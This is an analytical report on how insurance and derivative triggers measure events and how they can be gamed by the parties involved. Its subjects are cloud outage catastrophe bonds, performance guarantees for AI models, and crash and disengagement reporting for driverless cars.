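No public decision so far appears to have depended on the credit deterioration requirement. That could mean the requirement deters arranged defaults, or that few lenders would have tried again anyway after the regulators' warnings in 2018.

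The closest recent test of the committee system involved a different kind of credit event, a debt restructuring at the packaging company Ardagh. The committee split over whether the restructuring counted and referred the question to an outside panel, which ruled on 15 December 2025 that it did. Arnold notes in *Important Guidance on Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* that this was the first such referral in almost a decade. Splits that need outside review are therefore rare, even though the committee's members are firms from the swap market and may have money at stake.

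The committees also have trouble getting the facts. In July 2026, the body that governs the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees (2026) told them to draft rules for receiving more information, after discussing the use of private and confidential material. Such material could reveal a side deal that public filings leave out. But if the evidence stays confidential, a trader who loses money on the decision may be unable to check it.

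## Cloud outage cover: a digital failure measured from outside

Cumulus Re is a series of catastrophe bonds that pay the German reinsurer Hannover Re if a major cloud provider has a long enough outage. Cloud providers rent out computing power and storage over the internet, so one failure can stop work at thousands of companies. Amazon and Microsoft have far more control over their uptime than a rancher has over rainfall. But they aren't parties to the bonds and gain nothing from a payout, and the New York firm Parametrix measures the outage from outside.

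### The three bonds

Hannover Re reinsures insurers that sell cyber policies. A long cloud outage could bring claims on many of those policies at once, so it buys its own reinsurance, known as retrocession. Parametrix's *First-Ever Cloud Outage Catastrophe Bond Issued* (2024) explains that the original cloud outage bond pays if specific services in certain US cloud regions stop for longer than a set waiting period. A region is a group of data centres in one area, such as Northern Virginia.

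| | 2024 bond | 2025 bond | 2026 bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $13.75 million | $20 million | $35 million |
| Regions | United States | United States | United States and European Union |
| Waiting period | More than 24 hours | More than 24 hours | Different, but not public |
| Payout | None | None | None reported by early December 2026 |

The newest bond covers Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. According to Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026), the bond sorts the covered regions into three tiers by potential exposure, each with its own payout formula. This should reduce basis risk, since an outage in a heavily used region will lead to more claims than one in a lightly used region.

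Investors paid 93% of face value for the 2026 notes, which mature on 14 April 2027, according to Artemis' *Cumulus Re (Series 2026-1)*. They put in about $32.6 million and get back $35 million if no outage triggers a payout, a gain of 7.5%. Ignoring interest, investors who expect to profit must believe the expected loss is below 7% of face value.

Parametric triggers are as unusual in cyber risk as in the rest of the catastrophe bond market. In March 2026, Artemis' *Hannover Re renews Cumulus Re parametric cloud outage cat bond at $35m* (2026) counted 14 cyber bonds, and only the three Cumulus Re deals were parametric.

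### How an outside monitor measures an outage

The provider's own status page would be the simplest source for an outage trigger, but the provider decides when to post there, and outages are bad for its business. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates the start of its October 2025 outage to 11:48 PM Pacific time. AWS first reported the outage publicly at 12:11 AM, 23 minutes later. Such a delay would matter under a policy that pays by the hour, but hardly at all under one with a 24-hour waiting period. AWS also promises a full public summary only after problems with "broad and significant customer impact", and it decides which problems qualify.

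An outside monitor tests the service by using it as a customer would. It generally sends small requests, such as to save a file or start a server, every few seconds or minutes from several places, and records which ones fail and how long the others take. Testing from several places helps to distinguish a failure of the service from a fault in the monitor's own connection.

The contract then has to define an outage in terms of those results. Let f(t) be the share of test requests that fail at time t. An outage qualifies if f(t) stays at or above a severity threshold s for longer than the waiting period w. Suppose s is 50% and w is 24 hours. If 70% of requests fail for 20 hours, then 40% for ten minutes, then 70% for another 20 hours, the contract pays nothing unless it ignores short recoveries. India's drought policies had the same problem when 2 mm of rain restarted the count of dry days.

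The result also depends on what the monitor asks the service to do, as the AWS outage shows.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

A fault in an automated system left DynamoDB, an Amazon database service that many other AWS services rely on, without a working internet address in the Northern Virginia region. Amazon restored the address in under three hours, but the failure had set off others. AWS's summary and its status reports give several possible lengths for the outage:

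| What the clock measures | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in DynamoDB | 11:48 PM | 2:40 AM | 2 h 52 min |
| Failures to start new servers | 2:25 AM | 10:36 AM | 8 h 11 min |
| Connection errors in load balancers, which spread traffic across servers | 5:30 AM | 2:09 PM | 8 h 39 min |
| The whole event, in AWS's later summary | 11:48 PM | 2:20 PM | 14 h 32 min |
| The whole event, in status reports at the time | 12:11 AM | 3:01 PM | 14 h 50 min |

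Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, so a monitor that only checked a running server could have recorded no outage. Under a policy with an eight-hour wait, DynamoDB's failure would have been too short to count, but the failure to start new servers would have counted because it lasted 11 minutes longer than the wait.

None of these figures reaches the 24 hours that the 2025 Cumulus Re bond required. But some clusters of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, did not recover until 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the outage began. A trigger that counted until every service had recovered would have passed 24 hours because of a small group of customers.

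The bond's severity thresholds guard against this. Sharon Haran of Parametrix told Artemis that each covered service has its own threshold. In Artemis' *Amazon AWS outage not a catastrophe for parametric cyber* (2025), Haran said that complete unavailability lasted about 2.5 hours, and that recovery work then greatly reduced the impact for more than half of the region's users. Parametrix has since confirmed that the outage did not trigger the bond.

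Parametrix also sells outage policies to ordinary companies, with much shorter waiting periods, and those did pay. According to Artemis' *Parametrix pays claims swiftly after AWS outage triggers parametric policies*, Parametrix told brokers within 24 hours which clients the outage had affected, the clients returned a declaration of loss, and payment followed within two weeks. The declaration makes these policies less purely parametric. Like FloodFlash's proof of damage, it prevents most payouts to customers who lost nothing. But a company with a good backup system may have no loss to declare, so the policy rewards its preparation less than a pure parametric policy would.

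Many conventional cyber policies cover a failure at a supplier only after 8 to 12 hours, and some customers were down for longer than that. The modelling firm CyberCube estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million. The range is very wide, even though the outage's duration was well documented, because insurers can infer little about customers' losses from the length of an outage.

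### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

The first Cumulus Re bond had been in force for a few months when CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent out a faulty update. The update contained 21 data fields, but the software on customers' Windows computers expected 20, and the computers crashed. *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (Insurance Journal, 2024) reports that CyberCube estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion and thought this might be the largest single cyber insurance loss. Parametrix estimated $540 million to $1.08 billion for Fortune 500 companies alone, excluding Microsoft.

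The bond paid nothing. CrowdStrike was not one of the three named cloud providers, and the failure was in software on customers' machines, so a monitor testing cloud regions would have found those regions mostly working. Azure had a separate outage the same week, but Insurance Insider ILS's *Cumulus Re cyber bond thought safe after Microsoft Azure cloud outage* reported that it was not expected to trigger a payout either. Parametrix's *Cumulus Re Cat Bond Renews* (2025) confirms that the bond was not drawn down in its first year.

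Conventional cyber reinsurance was broader than a cloud outage bond. According to Insurance Insider's *Reinsurers could face unexpected aggregation risk from outage*, the broker Guy Carpenter noted that traditional proportional and aggregate cyber reinsurance covers all causes of loss, so it included the CrowdStrike failure. A reinsurer could therefore owe money on its ordinary contracts and recover nothing from a cloud outage bond.

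This is basis risk, though Hannover Re had knowingly bought cover through Cumulus Re for one kind of event, and the CrowdStrike outage was a different kind. A bond tied to the sponsor's losses might not have paid either. Analysts expected the insurer Beazley's CrowdStrike losses to fall well below the level at which the PoleStar Re cyber bonds it had sponsored start to pay, according to Artemis' *Beazley CrowdStrike losses expected well-below cat bond attachment*.

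### A near miss in the third year?

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed for most of its users. Microsoft's preliminary report put the customer impact at 23 hours and 50 minutes (cited in Hinton, 2026, *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods*). CyberCube counted about 18 hours of severe disruption and roughly 38 hours in total (quoted in Howard, 2026, *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*).

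By Microsoft's figure, the outage would fall ten minutes short of a 24-hour trigger like that of the first two bonds. It would fall well short by CyberCube's shorter figure and meet the trigger by CyberCube's longer one. But the 2026 bond has a different waiting period, and the published terms don't show whether Exchange Online is a covered service.

*Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026) reports that the investment manager Euler ILS expected industry losses of between $100 million and $1 billion, well below the level at which cyber catastrophe bonds attach. This suggests that holders of bonds tied to insurers' losses are unlikely to lose money, but it is weaker evidence about Cumulus Re, whose trigger depends on downtime. No payout or dispute over Cumulus Re has become public, and the bond runs until April 2027.

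This outage lasted longer than most waiting periods, but that alone does not entitle ordinary policyholders to payment. Some cyber policies cover a supplier's failure only if an attacker caused it, and Microsoft blamed a faulty technical change. Customers must also prove lost income. Joshua Gold, a lawyer quoted in *Why Microsoft Outage Will Test Cyber Insurance Policies* (Daly, 2026), said insurers commonly argue that a business made up its lost sales in some other way. A parametric policy avoids most of this argument.

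### Why the provider has little reason to cheat

A cloud provider could make a payout almost certain by switching off a region, but the money, up to $35 million, would go to Hannover Re, which has no way to cause an outage at Amazon. Hannover Re and Amazon could in theory make a deal like the one between GSO and Hovnanian. But Hovnanian's missed payment cost it almost nothing, while $35 million would be poor compensation to Amazon for losing one of its main regions for a day.

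A provider has a reason to make its uptime look better than it is, since reliability attracts customers. Outside monitoring limits this, but perhaps not completely, because a provider that recognised the monitor's requests could prioritise them during a partial outage. Nothing suggests that any provider does this, and a monitor can make its requests harder to recognise by using ordinary customer accounts.

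### Parametrix's own interests

Jamaica's bond relied on one organisation for the data and another for the calculation. For Cumulus Re, Parametrix modelled the risk and helped to price the bond, and it also collects the outage data and acts as calculation agent. Parametrix describes itself as the structuring agent too, but Artemis reports that Hannover Re structured the cover itself.

These roles give Parametrix conflicting incentives. Hannover Re is a valuable client and would like to be paid in a doubtful case. But Parametrix also wants investors to keep buying larger bonds, and three years without a payout help with that. Declaring an event that its model had treated as very unlikely would also make the model look bad. Parametrix sells policies on behalf of insurers too, and they would rather pay fewer claims.

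Parametrix's owners may also have an interest in whether the bond pays. JSA's *$27M Series B Backs Parametrix's Expansion into SLA Risk Transfer* lists Hannover Digital Investments among the lead investors in the company's latest funding round. The fund's name suggests that it belongs to the same group as Hannover Re, the bond's sponsor. If so, the sponsor's group owns part of the firm that decides whether the bond pays.

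There is no evidence that Parametrix has misreported an outage, and a false report would be hard to hide. Since 2025 bondholders have had a dashboard that shows the state of the covered regions in real time. It uses Parametrix's own data, but other firms monitor the same services. For example, ThousandEyes published its own account of the October 2025 failure in *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). Comparing such accounts would expose an invented day-long outage. A dispute over whether 48% or 52% of requests failed in the twentieth hour would be much harder to settle, because two monitors that send different requests can accurately record different failure rates.

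### When the insured runs the service

Parametrix also insures data centre operators against the penalties they owe tenants when they fail to provide the uptime promised in a service-level agreement (SLA). Parametrix's *Data Center SLA Insurance* warns that one 45-minute outage at a large data centre can lead to millions of dollars in credits to tenants, and that repeated breaches can let large tenants end their leases.

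Much of the demand comes from the AI boom. "Neoclouds" are companies that rent out the graphics processors (GPUs) used to train and run AI models. They often lease space from a data centre operator. The operator promises power and cooling, but the neocloud promises its customers working processors, storage and networks. Parametrix's *The SLA Mismatch at the Center of the Neocloud Model* argues that the neocloud can therefore owe its customers for failures the operator never promised to prevent. Lenders also care about this exposure. The chip maker Nvidia guarantees some neoclouds a minimum rental price for their processors, but Parametrix's *Who backstops the backstop?* points out that the guarantee doesn't cover a cluster that is down.

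Here the insured controls the measured quantity and benefits from the payout. Suppose $1 million of extra maintenance lowers an operator's yearly chance of a $5 million penalty from 30% to 5%. Without insurance, the maintenance saves the operator $1.25 million on average, which is more than it costs. If insurance pays 80% of the penalty, the operator saves only $250,000 and has reason to skip the maintenance. Skipping it raises the insurer's expected payout from $200,000 to $1.2 million a year. A perfect monitor would not prevent this moral hazard, because the outages would be real. The insurer has to limit it with deductibles, inspections or conditions on maintenance, though the operator's fear of losing tenants also helps.

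An operator is unlikely to cause an outage deliberately as long as the policy pays no more than the penalties the operator owes. But if a policy paid a flat $2 million for an outage that cost the operator $1.2 million in credits, the operator would gain $800,000 by causing one.

Measurement is probably harder as well. Anyone can open an account with a public cloud and test it, but a cluster rented to a single customer is closed to outsiders, so the operator or the tenant has to give the monitor access. Normally they check each other, because the operator owes the tenant a penalty for a recorded outage. Once an insurer pays most of that penalty, the operator has much less reason to dispute the tenant's figures.

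### Cover for AI services

Outside monitoring already extends to AI. Parametrix (2024) announced in February that it was tracking the availability of services including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. It had recorded more than 50 ChatGPT interruptions in 2023, averaging 2.5 hours each. That comes to at least 125 hours, or about 1.4% of the year, although some may have been partial.

Insurance specifically for AI outages is less developed. Parametrix said in 2024 that insurers could use its data to create such a product. As of November 2026, Parametrix lists cover for data centres, neoclouds and failures of critical systems, but no product named for AI model outages.

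General outage policies may also cover outages of AI services. Artemis' *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix* reports that in August 2026 the insurer AIG began offering its US cyber clients parametric cover for outages of cloud infrastructure, online software and "any other cloud-based technology services", subject to the policy's terms. The wording seems broad enough to include an AI model that a company reaches over the internet. The waiting period is two hours, so a ChatGPT interruption of the 2023 average length would be just long enough to qualify. The November 2026 failure at Microsoft also affected Copilot, its AI assistant, but no insurer has reported paying a claim for that part of the outage.

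### What an availability trigger misses

Even for a plain outage, hours of downtime are only a rough guide to loss. Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Daly that nobody yet knows whether a ten-hour outage costs ten times as much as a one-hour one. If it doesn't, a policy that pays a fixed amount per hour will not match the loss. Losses also vary between customers. Nir Perry, who runs the cyber analytics firm Cyberwrite, told Hinton that an email failure hurts a freight broker taking same-day bookings far more than most companies, which can wait.

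Wrong answers are a bigger gap for AI. A monitor that checks whether a service responds will record perfect uptime for a chatbot that answers every query but invents a refund policy. It will also miss a provider that switches customers to a weaker model when demand is heavy, as long as that model replies.

Something similar happened to Amazon during the October 2025 outage. Engineers had designed its support centre to bypass the account lookup system if that system stopped responding. The system kept responding, but with invalid information, so the bypass did not activate and the support centre locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. To catch such a failure, a monitor needs the correct answer for comparison. That is easy to provide for an account lookup but much harder for most of what people ask an AI model, which is why insurers treat cover for wrong outputs as a separate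 product.

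## Insured performance guarantees for AI models

Since 2018 the German reinsurer Munich Re has insured against wrong answers from AI models, now under the name aiSure. The policy pays when a model's measured accuracy falls below an agreed level. But the measurement usually relies on records held by the model's developer or its customer, and the choice of cases can change the result even if the model stays the same.

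### What aiSure covers

Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, an undated white paper, describes three types of AI insurance. The first backs a guarantee that an AI vendor gives its customers. For example, if a vendor promises to catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions and its software falls short, Munich Re pays for the customers' losses. The second covers a company's own losses from a model it runs itself, such as one a carmaker uses for final quality checks. The third covers lawsuits, for example over discrimination by a university's admissions software.

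The parties choose the metric and threshold for each policy. Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, began offering aiSure cover in February 2026, with limits of up to 15 million euros or dollars. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives Mosaic's examples: valuing properties within 10% of the final sale price, detecting 95% of defects, or detecting 98% of fraud. Existing records of predictions and outcomes show whether the model met the target.

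Past accuracy is also the main pricing metric. Munich Re examines how the developer built the model and how well it has performed, and charges less for more stable models. According to Emerj, the insurer estimates the probability distribution of the agreed metric and uses it to set the threshold. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023) presents one way to estimate the risk for models that predict numbers such as prices.

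A simple version of the idea tests the model on 999 past sales it has never seen. If 49 of its valuations miss by more than 10%, a cautious insurer counts the next one as a miss too and estimates the failure probability at 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Singh and colleagues prove that their own estimate is not lower than the true failure probability. Proofs of this kind assume that new cases resemble the old ones.

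Exclusions separate aiSure from other insurance. In South Africa, where the insurer iTOO launched aiSure in March 2026, the policy does not cover malicious attacks or decisions that a person still reviews, according to IT-Online. Vendors also add their own conditions. The security firm Deep Instinct offers an aiSure-backed ransomware warranty of up to $3 million per company. Business Insurance's *Deep Instinct to offer Munich Re backed ransomware warranty* reports that customers qualify only if they run the latest version on an eligible device, with protection set to moderate or higher.

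### How far it is parametric

Munich Re's *aiSure* page calls the Mosaic version "parametric-like". In Souter's *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage*, Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, says more precisely that the cover is indemnity-based but responds automatically once the model breaches a measurable threshold.

So the payout requires both that the model underperform and that someone suffer a loss, which sets the amount. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the company requires "no legal liability element", so a customer doesn't have to prove that anyone was negligent, but it still has to show what the errors cost. aiSure resembles FloodFlash's US flood policies in this respect.

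One example in Munich Re's marketing is further from a parametric design. A bank replaces its property valuers with its own AI model, and Munich Re covers mistakes "that a human valuer would not have made". To settle a claim, someone has to judge how a competent valuer would have valued the property at the time.

The closest aiSure has come to a preset payout is a guarantee from TWAICE, a German firm whose software estimates the health of electric-vehicle batteries. If an estimate was off by more than 2%, customers would receive eight times what they had paid, a Munich Re executive told Carrier Management (2022). The magazine says this means what they paid "for the battery", but the fee for the estimates seems more likely, since eight times the price of a battery would far exceed the cost of most wrong readings. Either way, the payout depends on what the customer paid, not on what the error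 cost them. A customer could therefore profit from an error, and whoever tests the battery in the laboratory would decide whether the customer is paid.

### Armilla's warranty and the problem of cause

Armilla, a Canadian company that tests AI models and arranges insurance for them, sells a similar warranty. One of its clients is MKIII, which predicts loan defaults for credit unions and small banks. Armilla tested MKIII's model for accuracy, fairness and robustness, and the warranty covers "verified losses" if accuracy falls below the thresholds Armilla set (Armilla AI, 2025). Munich Re also insures the model, and its *Case Study* describes cover for losses that MKIII incurs from inaccurate predictions.

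According to Lucas, in *AI makes mistakes?*, the insurance pays only for "excess errors" by the model, and does not cover defaults above the predicted number if they are due to interest rates, economic shocks or new regulation. Yet Munich Re lists "shifts in borrower behavior" among the covered causes. Borrowers behave differently when unemployment rises, so it is hard to say whether their defaults would be covered.

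Suppose the model predicts 200 defaults among 10,000 loans and 320 occur. If defaults at similar lenders rose by 30% over the same period, a contract could raise the expected number to 260 and treat the 60 defaults above that as the model's errors. This rule would be workable, but the published descriptions of the MKIII cover don't include how the parties divide the excess. Without such a rule, the insurer and the lender could argue about causes, as they would under an ordinary policy.

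Other AI policies cover more types of threat than performance guarantees do, but rely less on measurement. Using public materials rather than signed contracts, Leung and colleagues found that aiSure's claimed coverage included 12 of 55 types of AI threat, compared with 30 for Armilla's separate liability policy and 44 for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's policy. Those two policies respond to legal claims. A performance guarantee is narrower partly because the parties can test only failures they have defined in advance.

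### An audit of 1,000 decisions

Suppose a guarantee pays if more than 5% of 1,000 audited decisions are wrong, meaning 51 errors or more. If the auditor draws the decisions at random and the true error rate is *e*, the chance of a payout is

P(payout) = sum from k = 51 to 1,000 of C(1000, k) × eᵏ × (1 − e)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k decisions are wrong. At a true rate of 4%, the audit finds 40 errors on average and the chance of a payout is about 5%. At 6% it finds 60 on average, and the chance is about 90%. The trigger therefore distinguishes a good model from a bad one fairly well.

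Suppose the true error rate is 6% and the hardest fifth of cases account for half the errors. Out of 1,000 typical decisions, the 200 hard ones contain 30 errors, a rate of 15%. The other 800 also contain 30, a rate of 3.75%. If the auditor draws all 1,000 decisions from the easier group, the sample contains 37.5 errors on average, and the chance of a payout drops from 90% to about 2%.

The selection of decisions for an audit can also raise the measured error rate. Suppose the true rate is 4% and the hardest fifth of decisions again account for half the errors. Then 10% of the hard decisions are wrong, and 2.5% of the rest. If two-fifths of the decisions in a 1,000-decision audit are hard, the audit will find 55 errors on average, compared with 40 in a representative sample.

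| Audit sample | True error rate | Average errors found | Chance of payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 40 | 5% |
| Random | 6% | 60 | 90% |
| Hardest fifth left out | 6% | 37.5 | 2% |
| Share of hard cases doubled | 4% | 55 | 73% |

A bigger sample doesn't correct for leaving out hard cases. With 10,000 randomly chosen decisions, the trigger would almost never fire at 4% and almost always fire at 6%. But if the auditor left out the hard cases, the trigger would almost never fire at 6% either, because the larger sample would only give a more precise measurement of the wrong group.

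Hard cases can be left out of the measurement without any dishonesty. According to Lucas, MKIII told the Financial Times that one employee spends three hours a day reviewing borderline loan applications. A policy like iTOO's, which excludes decisions that a person reviews, would not count these applications. The exclusion is reasonable if the threshold is based only on the remaining cases. If the parties set it using all cases, the model will look better than they expected and the cover will be worth less.

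Some errors are also never recorded. Suppose a bank suffers 1,000 frauds and the software catches 970, a rate of 97%. If victims report only ten of the 30 it missed, the bank knows of 980 frauds and calculates a detection rate of 99%. The vendor appears to have met a 98% guarantee even though it fell short. The records for a house valuation model have a similar gap, because a house that doesn't sell has no final price to compare with the estimate.

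A vendor can also shift errors into a category the metric doesn't measure. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) argues that operators' calibration choices largely determine their exposure to liability. A fraud model's cut-off is one such choice. One setting might catch 970 of the 1,000 frauds and wrongly block 500 honest payments, while a stricter one might catch 985 and wrongly block 4,000. The stricter setting meets the 98% guarantee, though the bank's customers may well prefer the other. Adding a threshold for false alarms would prevent this. Deep Instinct guarantees a false-alert rate below 0.1% for its own software, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Deep Learning accuracy delivers industry’s First False Positive Prevention warranty*.

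### Who wants the error rate higher or lower

Each party's interest in the measured error rate can change during the policy:

| Party | Gains from a lower measured rate | Gains from a higher measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI vendor | When it is negotiating the premium or selling to new customers | When the insurer will compensate a customer the vendor wants to keep |
| Customer | When regulators or investors judge it by the model's accuracy | When it has suffered losses and wants to claim |
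| Insurer | When a claim is close to the threshold | When it is setting the premium |

The vendor has less reason to dispute a customer's count of errors once an insurer pays the compensation, as with a data centre's penalties for outages. To protect its reputation, the vendor might still prefer to settle a complaint quietly and report no failure.

Requiring proof of loss limits what a customer can gain by gaming the metric, since a customer that has lost nothing collects nothing. But even a model that meets its guarantee makes costly mistakes. Suppose the guarantee allows 50 errors, each error costs $10,000, and the audit finds exactly 50. The customer bears the $500,000 loss. If the policy covers every error once the limit is exceeded, reclassifying one more decision as wrong gets the customer $510,000. The parties will therefore argue about doubtful cases, and AI systems that write text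 produce many of them.

The insurer can influence the count too. Munich Re wants the developer of a generative model to define the model's permitted inputs clearly, for example by restricting the topics of queries. The insurer needs this definition to price the risk, but can also use it after a loss to argue that the difficult queries were outside the agreed range.

### When the input data change

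The mix of cases can also change during the policy without anyone choosing it. Slides from a Munich Re talk, published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023), distinguish two kinds of change. In covariate shift, the distribution of the model's inputs changes, as when a lender starts to receive more applications from self-employed people. In concept drift, the same inputs lead to different outcomes, as when fraudsters learn to imitate honest customers.

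In the example above, if the share of hard cases in the lender's actual business doubles, the true error rate rises from 4% to 5.5% and the chance of a payout from 5% to 73%. The last row of the table gives the same figures for a manipulated audit. The insurer can't tell from the audit result alone which of the two happened, so it has to compare the audited cases with the full set of decisions.

The only aiSure claims Munich Re has described in any detail are of this kind. Michael Berger, then its head of AI insurance, mentioned two in Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger* (2024). In one, a fraud detection model happened to receive more difficult cases than its training data had contained. In the other, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed, and the client's monitoring and retraining didn't catch up in time. The client lost money on automated decisions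 during the couple of months it needed to restore the model's accuracy. Berger said that Munich Re had not really seen a loss caused by a data science team's mistake.

Berger attributed the first claim to simple randomness, the kind of risk Munich Re intends to insure. That may be right, but in a business that makes millions of similar, independent decisions, chance alone barely changes the error rate. A sustained drop in accuracy there more likely means that the cases, the model or the selection has changed.

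No insurer has published how many claims it has received under these guarantees, how many it has refused or how much it has paid. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that the concept has claims experience behind it, but gave no figures. In Moonstone's *When AI becomes the risk, who will insure it?* (2026), Justin Naylor, iTOO's managing director, said of possible losses, "We don't know what they'll be." Outsiders therefore can't tell whether premiums match the risk or how often a measured failure led to payment.

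### The insurer's defences

The simplest protection against metric gaming is to test the model on held-out data, which its developer has never seen. Guarantees on live decisions are harder to game than a fixed benchmark because a vendor cannot train a model on sale prices or frauds that don't exist yet. But somebody still has to record the outcomes, and held-out data that omit the hard cases will make the model look more reliable than it is.

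Sampling rules written into the contract deal with that problem more directly. They can require a complete log of decisions, have a party with no stake in the payout draw the sample, and fix the share that must come from each type of case. In the example, a sample of 200 hard decisions and 800 others would restore the correct average of 60 errors. Munich Re asks for tests that cover the whole range of inputs or a representative sample, but concedes that this may be difficult where data are sensitive or proprietary, as in medicine and law. In those cases it would accept continuous testing based on human feedback, "with proper scrutiny". Sampling rules can't recover decisions missing from the log, and fixed shares go out of date if the business changes.

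Limits on retraining stop a vendor from getting a good model insured and then replacing it with a cheaper one. Limits that are too strict would worsen losses like Berger's second claim, since that model needed retraining sooner. A better rule might allow updates but require each new version to pass the agreed test before it is covered.

Many vendors build on a model they don't control, from a company such as OpenAI or Google. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at these upstream providers for now, because one failure could affect many policyholders at once. Munich Re suggests raising the price, changing the threshold or pausing the guarantee when it detects or expects a significant decline in the underlying model. A pause protects the insurer but leaves the customer uncovered when errors become more likely. The option to pause also gives the insurer a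 reason to expect declines too readily.

Retained losses, which the insured bears itself, reduce the reward for manipulation. If the policy in the example paid only for errors beyond the 50th, reclassifying one decision would bring the customer $10,000 instead of $510,000. Munich Re promises to pay the losses incurred, but it's unclear from that whether the first 50 errors would count. Retained losses don't deter a vendor from leaving out hard cases to make its model look good, since that vendor isn't seeking a payout.

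The company that sells the policy also needs a financial stake in the result. Naylor told Moonstone that an insurer might start with about 5% of the risk on a new product and pass the rest to reinsurers. If a false claim cost $1 million, that insurer would lose only $50,000, so it would have little reason to spend $100,000 checking the sample. The reinsurer would have to pay for the check or do it itself.

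## Driverless cars: disengagement counts, crash reports and insurance claims

Driverless cars probably have the longest public record of failures of any AI system. For years, companies told California how often their test cars had to give control back to a human. Since 2021 they have had to report crashes to the US road safety regulator, and insurers hold claims from people who blame the cars for damage or injury. An insurer could in principle base a trigger on any of the three:

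| Metric | Closeness to harm | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | Distant, since usually nobody is hurt | Routes, when test drivers step in, and what counts |
| Crash reports | Closer, though most crashes are minor | Filing, timing, damage estimates and often the mileage figure |
| Third-party claims | Closest, since somebody wants compensation | Settlements, but not who complains |

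Developers have less control over metrics that are closer to harm, but the metric closest to harm also takes the longest to produce data and covers the rarest events.

### Disengagements

California's former rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the state's Code of Regulations, applied to companies with testing permits. It defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. The company had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety.

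Suppose test drivers take over 400 times in 100,000 miles. A company that counts every takeover reports one disengagement every 250 miles. If it instead replays each one in a simulator and reports only the 20 it judges necessary, the rate falls to one every 5,000 miles, though the cars and drivers are the same.

Route choice also affects the number of disengagements. Suppose a car disengages once every 10,000 miles on motorways and once every 1,000 miles downtown. If it drives 50,000 miles on each, it will have about 55 disengagements. If it drives 90,000 miles on motorways and 10,000 downtown, it will have about 19.

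A trigger based on disengagements could also make testing more dangerous, because a company that wants a low count can tell its drivers to wait longer before they step in. To get a payout, a company can instead tell them to take over at every junction, which costs it almost nothing.

California dropped disengagement reports in regulations announced in April 2026. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. That description is broader than the wording of the old rule, which suggests that companies may not all have counted the same kinds of takeover.

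Companies now report a narrower category, in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably. They must submit a year's record of these failures when they apply to change their driverless testing. According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the industry had asked for this substitution. The new category is closer to what an insurer wants to know, but the company still decides whether a takeover followed a malfunction or was a precaution.

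The new rules help with one part of the problem, since the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists mileage among the data that companies must now provide. They help less with routes, because the DMV dropped a proposal to make operators of heavy driverless trucks submit every route they use. Companies had objected to the work involved.

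A contract tied to the old reports would also have lost its data source in 2026. Any trigger that uses a regulator's metric needs a fallback in case the regulator stops collecting it.

### What companies must report after a crash

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports since 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers fully automated systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises. Two of its rules make crashes harder to hide. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it switched off just before the collision. The company's duty to report begins when it hears of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. Incident reporting for general-purpose AI models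 could adopt the second rule.

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* sets out what changed in June 2025:

| | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes involving death, hospital treatment or a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| Minor crashes of fully automated cars | Report all of them | Report if damage will probably exceed $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
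| A month without crashes | Confirm that there were none | No report |
| Several companies responsible for one car | Each may have to report | One report is usually enough |

NHTSA wanted to reduce paperwork and found that it often took several days to follow up on one-day reports anyway. The changes seem reasonable for a regulator looking for defects, but they create problems for a trigger. A crash in which another driver scrapes a stationary robotaxi and does $600 of damage would have counted in May 2025 but does not count now. The crash count under a contract that ran through the change could have fallen even if the cars drove no better. The company also estimates whether the damage will exceed $1,000.

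Ending the monthly confirmations removed a small safeguard, because a company that hides its only crash of the month no longer has to file a false statement to do so. Consumer Reports (2025) criticised the new order for not doing enough about underreporting.

### From crash reports to a crash rate

Even complete crash reports would measure harm poorly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, used crash reports in July 2026 to compare Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers. Its researchers discarded about a quarter of the reports because they were duplicates, described events off public roads or weren't really crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). They then read the descriptions of damage and injury and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports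 that 78% of the incidents were too minor to call the police about.

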